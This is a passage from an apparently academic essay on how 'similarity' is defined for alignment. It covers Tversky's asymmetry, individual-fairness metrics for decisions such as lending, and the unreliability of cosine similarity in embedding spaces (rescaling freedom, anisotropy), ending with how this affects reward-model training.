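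It is also unclear what people mean by "similar", which the survey on the 50 actions left to respondents to interpret. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) compared people and language models on triplets of words. People sometimes matched by association, pairing "cat" with "meow", while models matched by type and chose "rat". The evidence is a handful of examples, but if people also pair arson with firefighting because both belong to the same scene, their similarity judgments will bring back the problem they were supposed to solve.

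### Tversky's objection

A deeper objection comes from Tversky (1977), who argued in *Features of Similarity* that similarity, as people judge it, is not a distance, so no fixed arrangement of points can reproduce it.

Distance and cosine similarity are symmetric, but human judgments of similarity often aren't. Of 69 Israeli students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. Two other groups rated the similarity of 21 pairs of countries, with the countries in each pair presented in opposite orders to the two groups. On average, they rated the less prominent country as more similar to the more prominent one than the other way round.

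Tversky explained this by proposing that people compare features and pay more attention to those of the item they are asking about. In his contrast model, the similarity of a to b is the weight of their shared features, minus α times the weight of the features only a has, minus β times the weight of the features only b has, with α larger than β. Suppose people think of 6 features that North Korea and China share, 2 that only North Korea has, and 10 that only China has. With α = 0.4 and β = 0.1, the similarity of North Korea to China is 6 − 0.8 − 1 = 4.2, and that of China to North Korea is 6 − 4 − 0.2 = 1.8.

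Similarity also depends on which other items are present. Tversky asked people which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the options were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, Sweden fell to 14% and Hungary rose to 60%. Poland made people notice which countries were communist, and Norway made them notice which were Nordic. In a fixed embedding space, changing the third option can't change whether Sweden or Hungary is closer to Austria.

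The Austrian case is extreme. Across 20 such sets, swapping the third option moved choices by 9 percentage points on average. Tversky also granted that symmetry holds in many contexts and is a useful approximation in many others. He expected asymmetry mainly when the question has a direction ("how similar is a to b?"), but the survey on the 50 actions asked how similar two actions were to each other.

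For alignment, though, the direction of comparison can matter. An owner might want a penalty for stealing candy to extend in full to stealing a car, but a penalty for stealing a car to extend only weakly to stealing candy. A kernel on vectors of equal length extends both penalties with the same strength.

### Weights that change with the context

The standard reply goes back to the psychologist Robert Nosofsky, who showed in 1986 that a geometric model can match human judgments very well if each context gets its own weights for the dimensions. For example, a model could give each country two coordinates, the first for being in Central Europe and the second for not being communist in 1977. Austria is then (1, 1), Sweden (0, 1) and Hungary (1, 0). The similarity of two countries is the weighted sum of the products of their matching coordinates. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, Austria's similarity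 is 0.6 to Sweden and 0.4 to Hungary. Changing the weights to 0.8 and 0.2 makes it 0.2 to Sweden and 0.8 to Hungary, which reverses the order without moving the points.

In *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) adapted image models so that their similarity scores depend on context. Their system picks the odd one out of three images, given a fourth image as context. It computes the similarity of images i and j as xᵢᵀA_c xⱼ, where xᵢ and xⱼ are their embeddings and A_c is a table of weights that a small network derives from the context image. In one example, the three images are of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. Without context, the model groups the two vehicles and removes the dog. With a deer as context, it groups the animals and removes the canoe, as people do.

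The tests used about 126,000 held-out trials and six image models, three of which other researchers had already fine-tuned on human similarity judgments. Those three began at 57% to 58% accuracy, where guessing gives 33%. Learning a better fixed arrangement raised their accuracy to 60% at most, while adding context raised it to between 67% and 69%. The gain from context was similar for the other three models, at 8 or 9 percentage points.

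These figures probably overstate how much context changes human similarity. In the original experiment, people saw a central image and chose the two most similar to it from eight others. Born and colleagues turned each trial into triplets of the two chosen images and one unchosen image, which counted as the odd one out. The right answer therefore depended on the central image, so a model that never saw it was at a disadvantage. A model with a single fixed distance could also have used the central image, by picking the image farthest from it as the odd one out, but the published comparison doesn't include that baseline.

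The reply also does not account for asymmetry, since xᵢᵀA_c xⱼ is the same in both directions. *Rethinking Word Similarity* (2025) suggests one way to get asymmetric similarities from ordinary embeddings. A classifier learns to recognise words from their vectors, and the similarity of one word to another is the probability that the classifier mistakes the first for the second. It may mistake "leopard" for "tiger" more often than "tiger" for "leopard".

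Tversky's objection counts much more clearly against a fixed distance than against embeddings. But answering it with weights requires somebody to supply them. Chong and colleagues fit 1,792 weights for each person on top of a shared image embedding, which also allows for some of the disagreement among people.

### How closely current embeddings match people

Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, showed 115 volunteers two pairs of words or images at a time and asked which pair's members were more alike. Each volunteer made 25 such choices. The researchers then made the same comparisons using cosine similarity in twelve widely used embedding models. Random guessing would match the volunteers' choices half the time.

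Seven text models, which compared only words, matched human judgments in 57% to 69% of cases, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large did best. Five multimodal models, which place images and text in one space, matched them in 52% to 57% of cases overall. The multimodal models did best when comparing images with images, and some fell below 50% on words alone.

People barely agreed with one another either. When exactly two volunteers judged the same comparison, they gave the same answer 53% of the time. Most of these comparisons mix words and images, because the benchmark spreads its judgments over many more comparisons of that kind. Comparisons with more than ten judgments mostly involve only words or only images, and their reported variance implies that two random volunteers would agree 56% to 60% of the time. A text model that matches people in 65% of cases thus seems to agree with a volunteer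 at least as often as another volunteer would.

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of word pairs. Li and colleagues paired words at random, so a volunteer might have to decide whether "bread" and "theory" are more alike than "car" and "sorrow", and few people have a settled view on that. Scores on such comparisons are also weak evidence of whether a model would group actions or moral claims as people do. Telling volunteers in what respect to compare the words would probably produce more agreement, but someone would first have to choose that respect.

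## The view that the people affected should define similarity for each decision

A nurse and a violinist with the same income and savings are similar applicants for a mortgage but very different ones for a seat in an orchestra. A fixed embedding space has only one distance between them. On a third view, people should define similarity separately for each decision, and those it affects should have a say in the definition.

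Research on individual fairness, which goes back to *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), made this choice explicit. The paper discusses a newspaper report on a tracking network that sorted visitors to a website into 66 groups, using data such as their shopping and browsing history. The bank Capital One used the groups to choose which credit cards to show visitors. Dwork and colleagues worried that such a system could steer members of minorities towards worse offers.

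Many tests for discrimination compare groups, for instance by checking that a university admits the same share of each. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, describes a university that passes this test by vetting majority applicants carefully and picking minority applicants at random. Hard-working minority applicants who are rejected have good reason to complain, but comparing the groups won't reveal that they were treated unfairly. Individual fairness instead requires a decision-maker to treat two people similarly if they are similar for the purpose of the decision.

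### The fairness condition

For every two people x and y, the condition is

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

M is the decision procedure, which gives each person a probability for every possible outcome. M(x) might be an 80% chance of a loan and a 20% chance of refusal. D measures how differently the procedure treats the two people. One common choice, total variation distance, adds up the differences in probability over all outcomes and halves the sum. If y has a 70% chance of a loan and a 30% chance of refusal, D is (0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.1. With only two outcomes, D is the difference in the chance of approval. The similarity metric, d, gives the distance between the two people for this particular decision, from 0 (alike) to 1 (as different as possible).

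The condition limits how differently two people can be treated and leaves the rest to the decision-maker. A lender can pick whichever permitted procedure earns the most, and Dwork and colleagues show how to find it efficiently. Which procedures are permitted therefore depends on d, the measure of how similar two people are.

Two hypothetical loan applicants differ by 0.1 in income and by 0.5 in career gap, where each feature is scaled so that the largest difference among all applicants is 1. The career gaps differ because the second applicant spent some years caring for a parent. The table shows three possible metrics. The middle one takes the plain average of the scaled differences, following the hiring example in *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020).

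| Metric | Distance | Second applicant's lowest permitted chance if the first has 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Income only | 0.1 | 70% |
| Average of income and gap | (0.1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.3 | 50% |
| Income plus 0.6 times the gap | 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 40% |

The last metric permits four times as much inequality as the first, and the condition does not determine which one to use. The applicant who cared for a parent would obviously prefer the first, while a lender whose records show more defaults after career gaps would want the last.

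Dwork and colleagues want the metric to be public and open to revision. They expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and where nobody knows who is truly similar, they would settle for society's best approximation. Their original proposal relies more on public bodies than on the people affected. But they also raise the possibility that users of an online service might choose from a menu of metrics, each of which protects certain attributes. They warn that other data can reveal an attribute that a user has excluded, and they leave open whether it makes sense to apply different metrics to different people.

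### Ways to obtain the metric

Most attempts to learn a fairness metric look for a weighted distance of the form

d(x, y) = √((x − y)ᵀK(x − y)),

where x and y are now the two people's vectors of features and K is a table of weights. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, point out that learning K amounts to learning an embedding, since the same distances result from giving each person a new vector and measuring in a straight line. A fairness metric is then an embedding geometry that somebody has chosen for one decision, and the methods differ mainly in who that is.

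The most direct way to learn who counts as similar is to ask. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, assumes a "human fairness arbiter" who knows the field, has no explicit biases and can tell who is similar to whom. Arbiters find triplet judgments fairly easy and exact distances very hard, so the method picks a reference person, uses triplet judgments to sort everyone else by distance from that person, and asks for exact distances at only a few points in the order. If Ann is 0.2 from the reference person and Bob is 0.5, they are at least 0.3 apart, and the method uses 0.3 even though the true distance could be as high as 0.7. Underestimating the distance is safe for fairness because it only makes the condition stricter, but it limits the lender's freedom. Two people who are both 0.5 from the reference person count as identical, however different they are, until a second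 reference person separates them.

For screening applications from junior software engineers, Ilvento suggests a group of human resources staff, managers and engineers as arbiters. The group does not include the applicants. The method assumes that all arbiters agree, and Ilvento leaves open who should appoint them.

Olson and colleagues allow for mistakes in the experts' judgments. They apply the Bradley–Terry model, which reward models use for preferences, to triplet judgments, with squared distances in place of scores. Under this model, experts err most often when the two distances are nearly equal. Their algorithm estimates the weights, then refines them by gradient descent, and they prove that it approaches the true metric as the number of people grows. In their experiments, they trained classifiers to be fair by the learned metric, and the classifiers' fairness differed by less than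 1% when measured by the true metric.

However, a program, not people, generated the answers to those questions from a random metric. Each possible triplet had a 50% chance of inclusion, which for 120 people comes to about 840,000 answers. The experiments show that the algorithm can find a metric if one exists and the experts' errors are random, but they provide no evidence that experts on lending or medicine share a metric.

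Judgments that people have already made are easier to collect. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2019) used data on COMPAS, a tool that predicts for American judges whether a defendant will reoffend. Twenty people who said they had served on a jury read about 200 defendants and rated how likely each was to commit another crime within two years. Wang and colleagues counted defendants with close ratings as similar and fitted weighted distances to the ratings. In a second test, on the tool's own risk scores, their method got 38% of comparisons wrong, against 40% for an unweighted distance. When the comparisons were clearer, the error rates were 30% and 35%.

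The jurors were estimating risk, and they earned a bonus for bail decisions that matched what the defendants later did. The metric therefore captures who looked equally dangerous to them, which may differ from who deserves the same treatment. The jurors also disagreed about what to do with equally dangerous people. Among the defendants they considered extremely likely to reoffend, one juror would have granted bail to 76.5% and another to none. A similarity metric can't settle that dispute, because both jurors may be treating similar people similarly.

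Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, ask people only to mark pairs who are equally deserving. Successful researchers in programming languages, for example, typically have fewer citations than successful researchers in machine learning, so a recruiter might link two people with very different counts. If even this is too hard, the recruiter can rank the researchers in each field separately and link people at the same level, such as the top tenth of each. Training then gives everyone a new vector, with one penalty for separating people whose data are close and another for separating linked pairs, and the developer decides how much each penalty counts.

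Lahoti and colleagues tested this method on a simulated admissions dataset in which coaching had inflated one group's test scores. The method placed equally able applicants from both groups near each other and predicted more accurately who would finish graduate school. But the researchers had built equal ability into the data, and a simulated judge supplied the links. With real people, whoever chooses the links decides who is equally deserving. Linking people by rank assumes that the best tenth of one group deserves the same as the best tenth of the other.

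The fourth approach starts from embeddings that a model has already learned and removes differences that shouldn't count. *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a method in which designers pick a group of examples they consider comparable. The method finds the directions along which these examples vary most and ignores them when measuring distance. If two names have the embeddings (0.9, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.3) and the method ignores the first direction, the distance between them falls from 0.8 to 0. In the loan example, the same step would remove the career gap and leave a distance of 0.1.

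Mukherjee and colleagues tried this on word embeddings with 1,200 popular baby names, on the grounds that a program screening résumés should treat all names alike. In the original space, European-American names were closer to pleasant words than African-American names were. After they removed 50 directions, five of seven such unfair associations were no longer statistically significant, while flowers remained closer to pleasant words than insects did. The association linking men's names with careers and women's names with family shrank from an effect size of 1.69 to 0.53, but the one linking men with mathematics and women with the arts remained significant in every version they tried. Here the designers judged that names are comparable.

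None of these studies questioned loan applicants, job applicants or defendants, though the mathematics would allow it. Applicants could answer triplet questions about anonymous cases, the organisers of a consultation can learn a similarity measure from participants' votes, and people can compare a system's representation of them with their own description. However, applicants have a stake in the answers. Someone with a long career gap gains if gaps are ignored, whereas Ilvento wants arbiters without arbitrary preferences. A lender's staff also have a stake, and they may know less about why people leave work.

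### What the condition leaves open

Fleisher accepts that treating similar people differently is a sign of unfairness, but denies that similar treatment is enough for fairness. A university that rejects every applicant satisfies the condition, since D is 0 for every pair. So does a court that adds the same unjustified amount to everyone's risk score. Fleisher thinks a capable student could rightly call the universal rejection unfair, and so is unconvinced by the reply that fairness concerns only comparisons between people and that such conduct is wrong in some other way.

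Räz (2023), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, notes that a university that cheats by rejecting everyone loses the students it wants. But a decision-maker can cheat more selectively. Suppose scores that satisfy the condition run from 0 to 1. The decision-maker leaves scores up to 0.5 unchanged, replaces each score s between 0.5 and 0.6 with 1 − s, and lowers every score above 0.6 by 0.2. No two scores end up further apart than before, so the condition still holds. Yet an applicant who had 0.6 now has 0.4 and ranks below one who still has 0.5. If one group has many members between 0.5 and 0.6, its best candidates in that range now rank behind its weaker ones. Räz and Fleisher both recommend combining individual fairness with tests that compare groups.

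Fleisher's more basic objection is that the condition is circular as a definition of fairness. In Fleisher's example, one university uses race to predict success, and the prediction is accurate because racism at the university and in the job market holds black students back. Another adds points to black applicants' test scores because the test may be biased and they have less access to preparation. Both universities can satisfy the condition with a metric in which race counts. Distinguishing between them requires a moral judgment about when race may count, which the condition doesn't supply.

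A defender can concede this and still find the metric useful for collecting people's moral judgments and applying them consistently. Fleisher calls this reply promising. It also suits alignment, which has to extend people's judgments to new cases. But extending those judgments consistently also extends the judges' biases. Olson and colleagues treat errors as random, in which case more answers bring the estimate closer to the truth. If most experts give career gaps too much weight, more answers bring the estimate closer to that excessive weight instead.

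Some values may also not be measurable on one scale. In Fleisher's example, an admissions committee can't decide between Bridget, who volunteers for charity, and Claire, who wins science competitions. Claire then raises her test score from 1300 to 1320, and the committee still can't decide. If indecision means that two applicants are equally far from the ideal one, Bridget is as far from the ideal as Claire is with either score. But the higher score moves Claire closer to the ideal, so no set of distances fits. The argument's weak step is treating indecision as equality, and a relaxed version of Ilvento's method lets arbiters answer "too close to call". Even so, the metric must contain an exact distance for each pair, and the committee's values may not determine one.

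Räz's result about large feature spaces matters most for embeddings. Suppose the data contain something that identifies each person uniquely, such as a fingerprint or a DNA sequence, and the metric puts any two people who differ in any respect at distance 1. D can't exceed 1, so every decision procedure satisfies the condition, and the decision-maker can treat each person as it pleases. Less extreme metrics can have nearly the same effect if they give enough weight to features that single people out. If two applicants' embeddings have 1,000 numbers each and differ by only 0.001 in every one, adding up the differences gives a distance of 1.

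A defender would reply that this is why the metric should be public, so that anyone could see that a lender was taking fingerprints into account. Räz sees some merit in that reply. Publishing the metric works much less well when the features are coordinates of a learned embedding, because people who inspect the weights can't tell what each weight applies to.

### People who want different things

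Equal treatment can also leave people worse off. Kim, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Informed Fairness*, imagine a career fair where three equally qualified students each hope for an interview with a different employer. The distances between them are 0, so the condition requires identical chances for all three. If each student gets each employer with probability 1/3, on average one student gets their first choice. Giving all three their first choice would violate the condition. The loss can grow with the number of options. If there were ten employers and each was the favourite of a tenth of the students, identical chances would give only a tenth of the students what they want. If most students share a favourite, the organisers may give everyone the majority's choice and ignore what the minority wants.

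Kim and colleagues propose a weaker condition that allows unequal treatment when it suits the person concerned. For every pair of people x and y, x must like their own treatment at least as much as some treatment within distance d(x, y) of y's. At the career fair, each student prefers their own interview to the others', so the obvious solution meets this condition. The metric still matters, because the condition does not entitle a much weaker student who envies one of the three to the same interview.

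Kim and colleagues themselves point out a loophole in the weaker condition. Suppose everyone is similar and values outcome A, and nobody values B or C, but the decision-maker profits most from giving B to half the people and C to the rest. The original condition rules out this split, and A may be the most profitable outcome that remains. The weaker condition allows it, because neither group envies the other. Requiring a minimum level of welfare would close the loophole.

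### What the view asks of a language model

A bank that uses a language model to rank loan applications knows what the decision is and whom it affects. It can agree on a metric with a regulator or with borrowers, give the model pairs of applications that differ only in a career gap, and check whether the recommendations differ by more than the metric allows. Dwork and colleagues note that a metric can be used to check a finished system this way even if it relies on data the system is never given.

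A general assistant has no such list of decisions. The same model helps with loan letters, medical questions and poems, each of which would need its own metric. To pick the right metric, the model would have to recognise what kind of decision a request involves, and it would do so using the learned similarity that the metric was supposed to replace.

The left side of the condition also causes trouble. Total variation distance compares exact outcomes, and a language model's outcomes are texts. If a model always tells one person "you qualify" and another "you are eligible", D is 1, its maximum, although both got the same answer. A sensible D must therefore measure how much two responses differ in meaning, so somebody has to choose a second notion of similarity.

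It is also hard to say who is affected. A reference letter affects the candidate, the employer and the rival candidates, most of whom take no part in the conversation. During preference training, a rater's judgment about one response also changes the scores of responses to people the rater has never thought of. Kim and colleagues' condition suits an assistant in one respect, since users want different things. But it counts only the preferences of the person who receives the treatment, and a user may be happy with a response that harms someone else.

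Letting every user choose their own metric would not solve this. Suppose the applicant with the career gap sets the distance between the two applicants at 0.1 and the other applicant sets it at 0.4. To satisfy both, a procedure must keep the difference in their treatment within 0.1. Each additional metric can lower this limit but never raise it, and for almost any two people, some user among millions will consider them alike. The model would end up treating nearly everyone the same, regardless of what they wanted from it.

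A developer could still apply the view to a few kinds of high-stakes decisions. For refusals, the developer could ask users and potential victims of misuse which of two requests is more like a third for the purpose of deciding whether to help. Olson and colleagues suggest that their algorithm could learn metrics from human feedback as part of RLHF, though they leave this to future work. For all other decisions, the model would keep using the similarities it learned in training.

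## The view that an embedding space has no similarity of its own

On the views so far, an embedding space can get similarity right or wrong. A sceptic would say that the space contains only vectors, and that similarity appears when someone chooses a way to compare them.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this argument before embeddings existed, in a 1972 essay translated into French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020). He argued that any two things are alike in some respect, so calling them similar means little until someone names the respect. At an airport, the pilot compares bags by weight, while passengers compare them by owner and destination. In another of Goodman's examples, one glass holds water, a second holds colourless hydrochloric acid, and a third holds water coloured bright red with vegetable dye. The two colourless liquids look more alike, but someone choosing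 what to drink should group the two glasses of water together.

Counting shared properties doesn't show which things are more similar. If belonging to any possible group counts as a property, then in a world of n things every pair shares the same number of properties, 2ⁿ⁻². In a world that contains only a dog, a wolf, a hammer and a saw, the dog shares four properties with the wolf and four with the saw. Counting only the important properties doesn't solve the problem, Goodman argues, because importance depends on the context and on who is asking.

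Goodman applied the same reasoning to prediction. Whatever happens, the future will resemble the past in some way, because some curve runs through all the old data points and any new one. Similarly, whatever a model trained on human judgments does in a case nobody judged, its behaviour follows the examples in some respect.

Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, take this seriously but think the notion of similarity can withstand it. They argue that comparing two things selects the respects in which they are compared, in ways psychologists can study. If so, people's judgments of similarity can change with context, as they did for Tversky's countries, without being arbitrary. One could defend embeddings similarly, since training has already selected the features that a vector records, but the relative weights of those features may still be unsettled.

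### Rescaling that changes no prediction

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, turned this into a mathematical result. They studied recommender systems that give each user and film a vector and predict a user's interest in a film from the inner product of the two. Suppose someone doubles the first number in every user's vector and halves the first number in every film's. The two changes cancel, so every prediction stays the same, but the angles between film vectors change.

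| Version | User | Film P | Film Q | Predicted interest in P and Q | Cosine of P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | 3 and 1 | 0.6 |
| User's first number × 2, films' ÷ 2 | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 3 and 1 | 0 |
| User's first number × 4, films' ÷ 4 | (4, 1) | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, −1) | 3 and 1 | −0.6 |

Users could not tell the three versions of the recommender apart, yet P and Q are similar in one, unrelated in another and opposed in the last. Similarity between users changes in the opposite direction. A second user at (1, −1) has a cosine of 0 with the first user in the original version and 0.6 after the doubling.

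Whether training leaves this freedom depends on the penalty that developers add to stop the model from fitting noise. If the penalty applies only to the product of the two sets of learned factors, it is equal for all three versions, so the objective does not distinguish between them. If it applies to the users' vectors and the films' vectors separately, only one solution remains, apart from rotations, which don't change the angles between vectors. The penalty on the product is common and is equivalent to a form of dropout, in which training randomly hides some of the inputs. Steck and colleagues cite earlier tests in which it predicted unseen data better than the separate penalties did.

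In the most extreme case, the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, and one permitted rescaling makes every item perpendicular to every other, so that each is similar only to itself. Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items that fell into five known clusters, using vectors of 50 dimensions. Three reasonable rescalings of the same solution gave very different results for which items belonged together.

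They proved their result only for linear models. They expect deep networks to have the same problem or a worse one, because developers combine several kinds of penalty and each layer may end up with its own scaling. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) extends the point from rescaling to every invertible linear change of coordinates, including those that mix the dimensions. Two embedding systems related by such a change can hold the same information but give different cosine similarities.

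### Training on vectors of equal length

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the mathematics but attributes the problem to training. If training holds every item's vector at length 1, it rules out a rescaling such as the one in the table, which would change the lengths. Cosine then has a definite value and ranks neighbours in the same order as straight-line distance, so the analyst no longer has to choose between the two. The constraint has to apply during training, because dividing the finished vectors by their lengths doesn't undo the effect on their directions of whichever scaling the training happened to reach.

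The proof does not cover the case where P and Q are the only films. Some rescalings would then keep both at length 1 and still change their cosine. But a third film at (1, 0) would rule out those rescalings, and real systems have thousands of items, so the conclusion should hold in practice.

The reply covers many uses of embeddings. Bouhsine lists CLIP, the image model SimCLR and sentence-transformers, a widely used family of text embedding models. All of them compare normalised vectors during training, as contrastive training with cosine similarity generally does. The reply doesn't cover recommenders trained on plain inner products or embeddings normalised only after training. It also doesn't cover vectors taken from inside a language model, because next-token training doesn't compare them by cosine. Reward models usually start from these vectors.

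A definite similarity value also may not be the right one. Steck and colleagues make this point about the penalty that leaves only one solution. It applies equally to contrastive training, where the values reflect the choices of whoever selected the pairs.

### Anisotropy and the shared offset

A separate problem is anisotropy, the high cosines between unrelated items. Researchers usually measure it by averaging the cosines of random pairs. An average near 0 suggests that the vectors point in all directions, and an average near 1 suggests that they form a narrow cone. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compares vectors taken at the ends of different prompts and reports averages of about 0.2 for a Llama and a Mistral model and about 0.8 for a Pythia model. A cosine of 0.7 would therefore be remarkable in the Llama model but below average in the Pythia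 model. A developer who removed training items with cosines above 0.7 would probably discard most of the data if they used the Pythia vectors.

A high average cosine can come from an offset that all the vectors share. The vectors (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3) have an inner product of 9 and a length of √10 each, so their cosine is 0.9. Removing the shared 3, which can't distinguish the two items because it is the same for both, leaves (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose cosine is 0.

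Something close to this happens in real models. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the average cosine into one contribution per dimension. (In the example, the third dimension contributes all of the 0.9.) They tested the language models BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, each with 768 dimensions. In XLNet's eleventh layer, the average cosine was 0.98, and a single dimension contributed more than 99% of it. In its final layer, one dimension averaged 180 while the others averaged about 0. The older word embeddings word2vec and GloVe had no such dimension.

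In the later layers, these dimensions have large values that also vary a lot between words, so they can change which pairs rank as most similar as well as raise all the cosines. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed one of the 768 dimensions from BERT's eleventh layer, the new cosines explained less than 5% of the variation in the old ones, so the pairs that counted as similar changed almost completely. They call such dimensions "rogue dimensions" and found that they correlate strongly with a word's position in the text and with punctuation. Standardising each dimension, by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, brought the cosines closer to human judgments of word similarity.

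Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, object that average cosine doesn't measure anisotropy. In statistics, a cloud of points is isotropic if it varies equally in every direction, wherever its centre lies. Average cosine, the usual measure, mostly detects how far the centre is from the origin. It is near 1 for a perfectly round cloud far from the origin and 0 for a long, thin cloud centred there.

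They prefer a score that *IsoScore* (2021) introduced. It rotates the data onto its principal components (perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the data vary along them), takes the variance along each, and measures how far these variances are from being equal. The published steps simplify to

IsoScore = (P − 1)/(n − 1), where P = (sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances)

and n is the number of dimensions. P is roughly the number of directions that the data really use. With two dimensions and equal variances, P is 2 and the score is 1. With variances of 9 and 1, P is 100/82 = 1.22 and the score is 0.22. Adding 3 to every item's coordinates changes neither result.

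### Where anisotropy comes from

An older explanation is that next-word training keeps pushing the vectors of rare words in a common direction, away from the origin. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested this on models that read characters or bytes, which rare words should hardly affect. All of them had high average cosines in at least one layer. So did nearly all the speech and image transformers they tested, but most convolutional image models, an older design, did not.

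Godey and colleagues suspect that self-attention causes the shared offset. Self-attention sets how much each token in a transformer draws on every other, based on the inner product of a "query" vector for one token and a "key" vector for the other. A larger inner product means more attention. When they added a shared offset to the inputs of an untrained transformer block, its attention became sharper, concentrating on fewer tokens. In versions of BERT saved during training, the average query and the average key drifted along a common line, either together or in opposite directions, which made the inner products larger in magnitude as attention sharpened. On this account, a model benefits from focusing its attention, and the offset helps it do so.

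"Inherent" is too strong a word for this. Two of Godey and colleagues' own image transformers had low average cosines, and Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, found that the large Pythia models have isotropic embeddings. Machina and Mercer attribute the isotropy to the model's final normalisation layer, whereas the average of 0.8 for Pythia was measured without the last layer. Whether Pythia counts as anisotropic may depend on which layers are measured.

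It is not clear that anisotropy is a defect. Rudman and Eickhoff fine-tuned three language models on nine tasks while raising or lowering their IsoScore, and found that lower isotropy usually gave better performance. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, estimated a few leading directions from models' activations during training, and found that the training gradients had unusually large components along them. So learning happens at least partly along these directions. A model may need them to perform its task even if they make cosine a worse measure of how similar two sentences are.

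### When cosine is unreliable

Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested how much this matters in practice by comparing nineteen similarity measures on nineteen encoders, which are models that turn a text into a vector. The study used seven datasets of sentence pairs with labels, such as whether two questions are duplicates, and scored each measure by its Spearman correlation with the labels.

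The results depended on how much of an encoder's variance lay in its most variable coordinate. In ten encoders this share was below 1%, and the best alternative to cosine improved the correlation by only 0.001 on average. In the other nine it improved the correlation by an average of 0.055, from 0.324 with cosine. The measures that did better either compare coordinates by rank or add up absolute differences, which limits the influence of one very large coordinate. In GPT-2, the most extreme case, one coordinate held 41% of the variance, and pairs of random sentences had an average cosine of 0.996.

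To check the cause, Parupudi removed the ten strongest directions from each encoder. In the nine uneven encoders, cosine's score rose from 0.324 to 0.417 and the advantage of the alternatives shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank that advantage by only 10%. In the evenly spread encoders, removing the strongest directions made cosine slightly worse, because they carried real information. Parupudi says this isn't quite proof, since removing those directions also removes whatever else they contain.

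Most of the evenly spread encoders had been trained to be compared by cosine, which supports Bouhsine. But E5-Mistral was also trained that way and was still uneven enough for the alternatives to help, while multilingual BERT was not and was evenly spread. Measuring the space is therefore better than relying on how the developers trained it. The share of variance in the top coordinate predicted the gain from the alternatives with a linear correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.69 for average cosine and about 0.55 for IsoScore. GPT-2 alone accounts for part of that lead, and the measures were closer by rank correlation.

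Cosine is mostly reliable for ordinary search and matching with a purpose-built embedding model. People who compare raw vectors from a language model have more reason to worry. A sceptic could accept both points, because "reliable" here means agreeing with labels that come from people with a particular purpose. The encoder that is best at finding duplicate questions may be poor at other comparisons, and measuring variance would not reveal that.

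### The similarity a model uses

*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) explains that a language model scores each possible next token by the inner product of that token's vector with the vector for the context. Cosine similarity, which an analyst computes from outside the model, also divides by the vectors' lengths, so it may differ from what the model uses.

Timkey and van Schijndel set one dimension at a time to zero and recorded how much the model's predictions changed. The dimensions that dominated cosine similarity were not the ones that most affected the predictions, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT's final layer. An analyst who relied on cosine in these models would mostly be studying dimensions that matter much less to the models' output.

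The freedom that Steck and colleagues found doesn't affect the inner products that a model uses for its predictions. In the film example, the predictions stayed at 3 and 1. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) relies on the same fact. If the coordinates of a language model's internal vectors change, the directions that read words out of those vectors change to compensate, so each readout keeps its value. One can then call two words similar if their readouts rise and fall together across a large sample of text. This similarity depends on the sample rather than the coordinates, so Goodman would presumably say that the sample is now the frame of reference.

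Researchers can also redefine the angles. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses a "causal inner product", which corrects for correlations in the representation space so that concepts that can vary independently are roughly perpendicular. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) uses a different inner product, under which the angles between representations centre close to 90° instead of being shifted by a shared direction. Both choices seem sensible, but in each case researchers decided what should count as perpendicular.

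The argument so far favours the sceptic, but training complicates the matter. In the worked example at the start, a reward model learned from a single comparison, and the score of an unseen response A rose by 0.1. If the base model had doubled the second number in each of its vectors, and its next layer had halved the matching weights, it would write the same text as before. Suppose the reward model's new final layer is then added, with its weights at zero, and trained on the same comparison with the same step size. The preferred response is still at (1, 0), but the rejected one is now at (0, 2) and A is at (0.8, 1.2). The training step moves the weights to (0.5, −1), and A's score falls by 0.8.

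A rescaling that nobody could detect in the base model's text has reversed the effect of the rater's judgment on A. Even if the scaling is an accident, it affects later training. The sceptic is right that a set of vectors doesn't determine a similarity by itself, but it does when combined with a training procedure. The procedure determines which inner product measures how much training on one example affects another. A developer who wants to predict these effects should compute that inner product, or the corresponding one for gradients if the whole network is being trained. Cosines from a separate embedding model may give a very different answer.

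### Where the four views part

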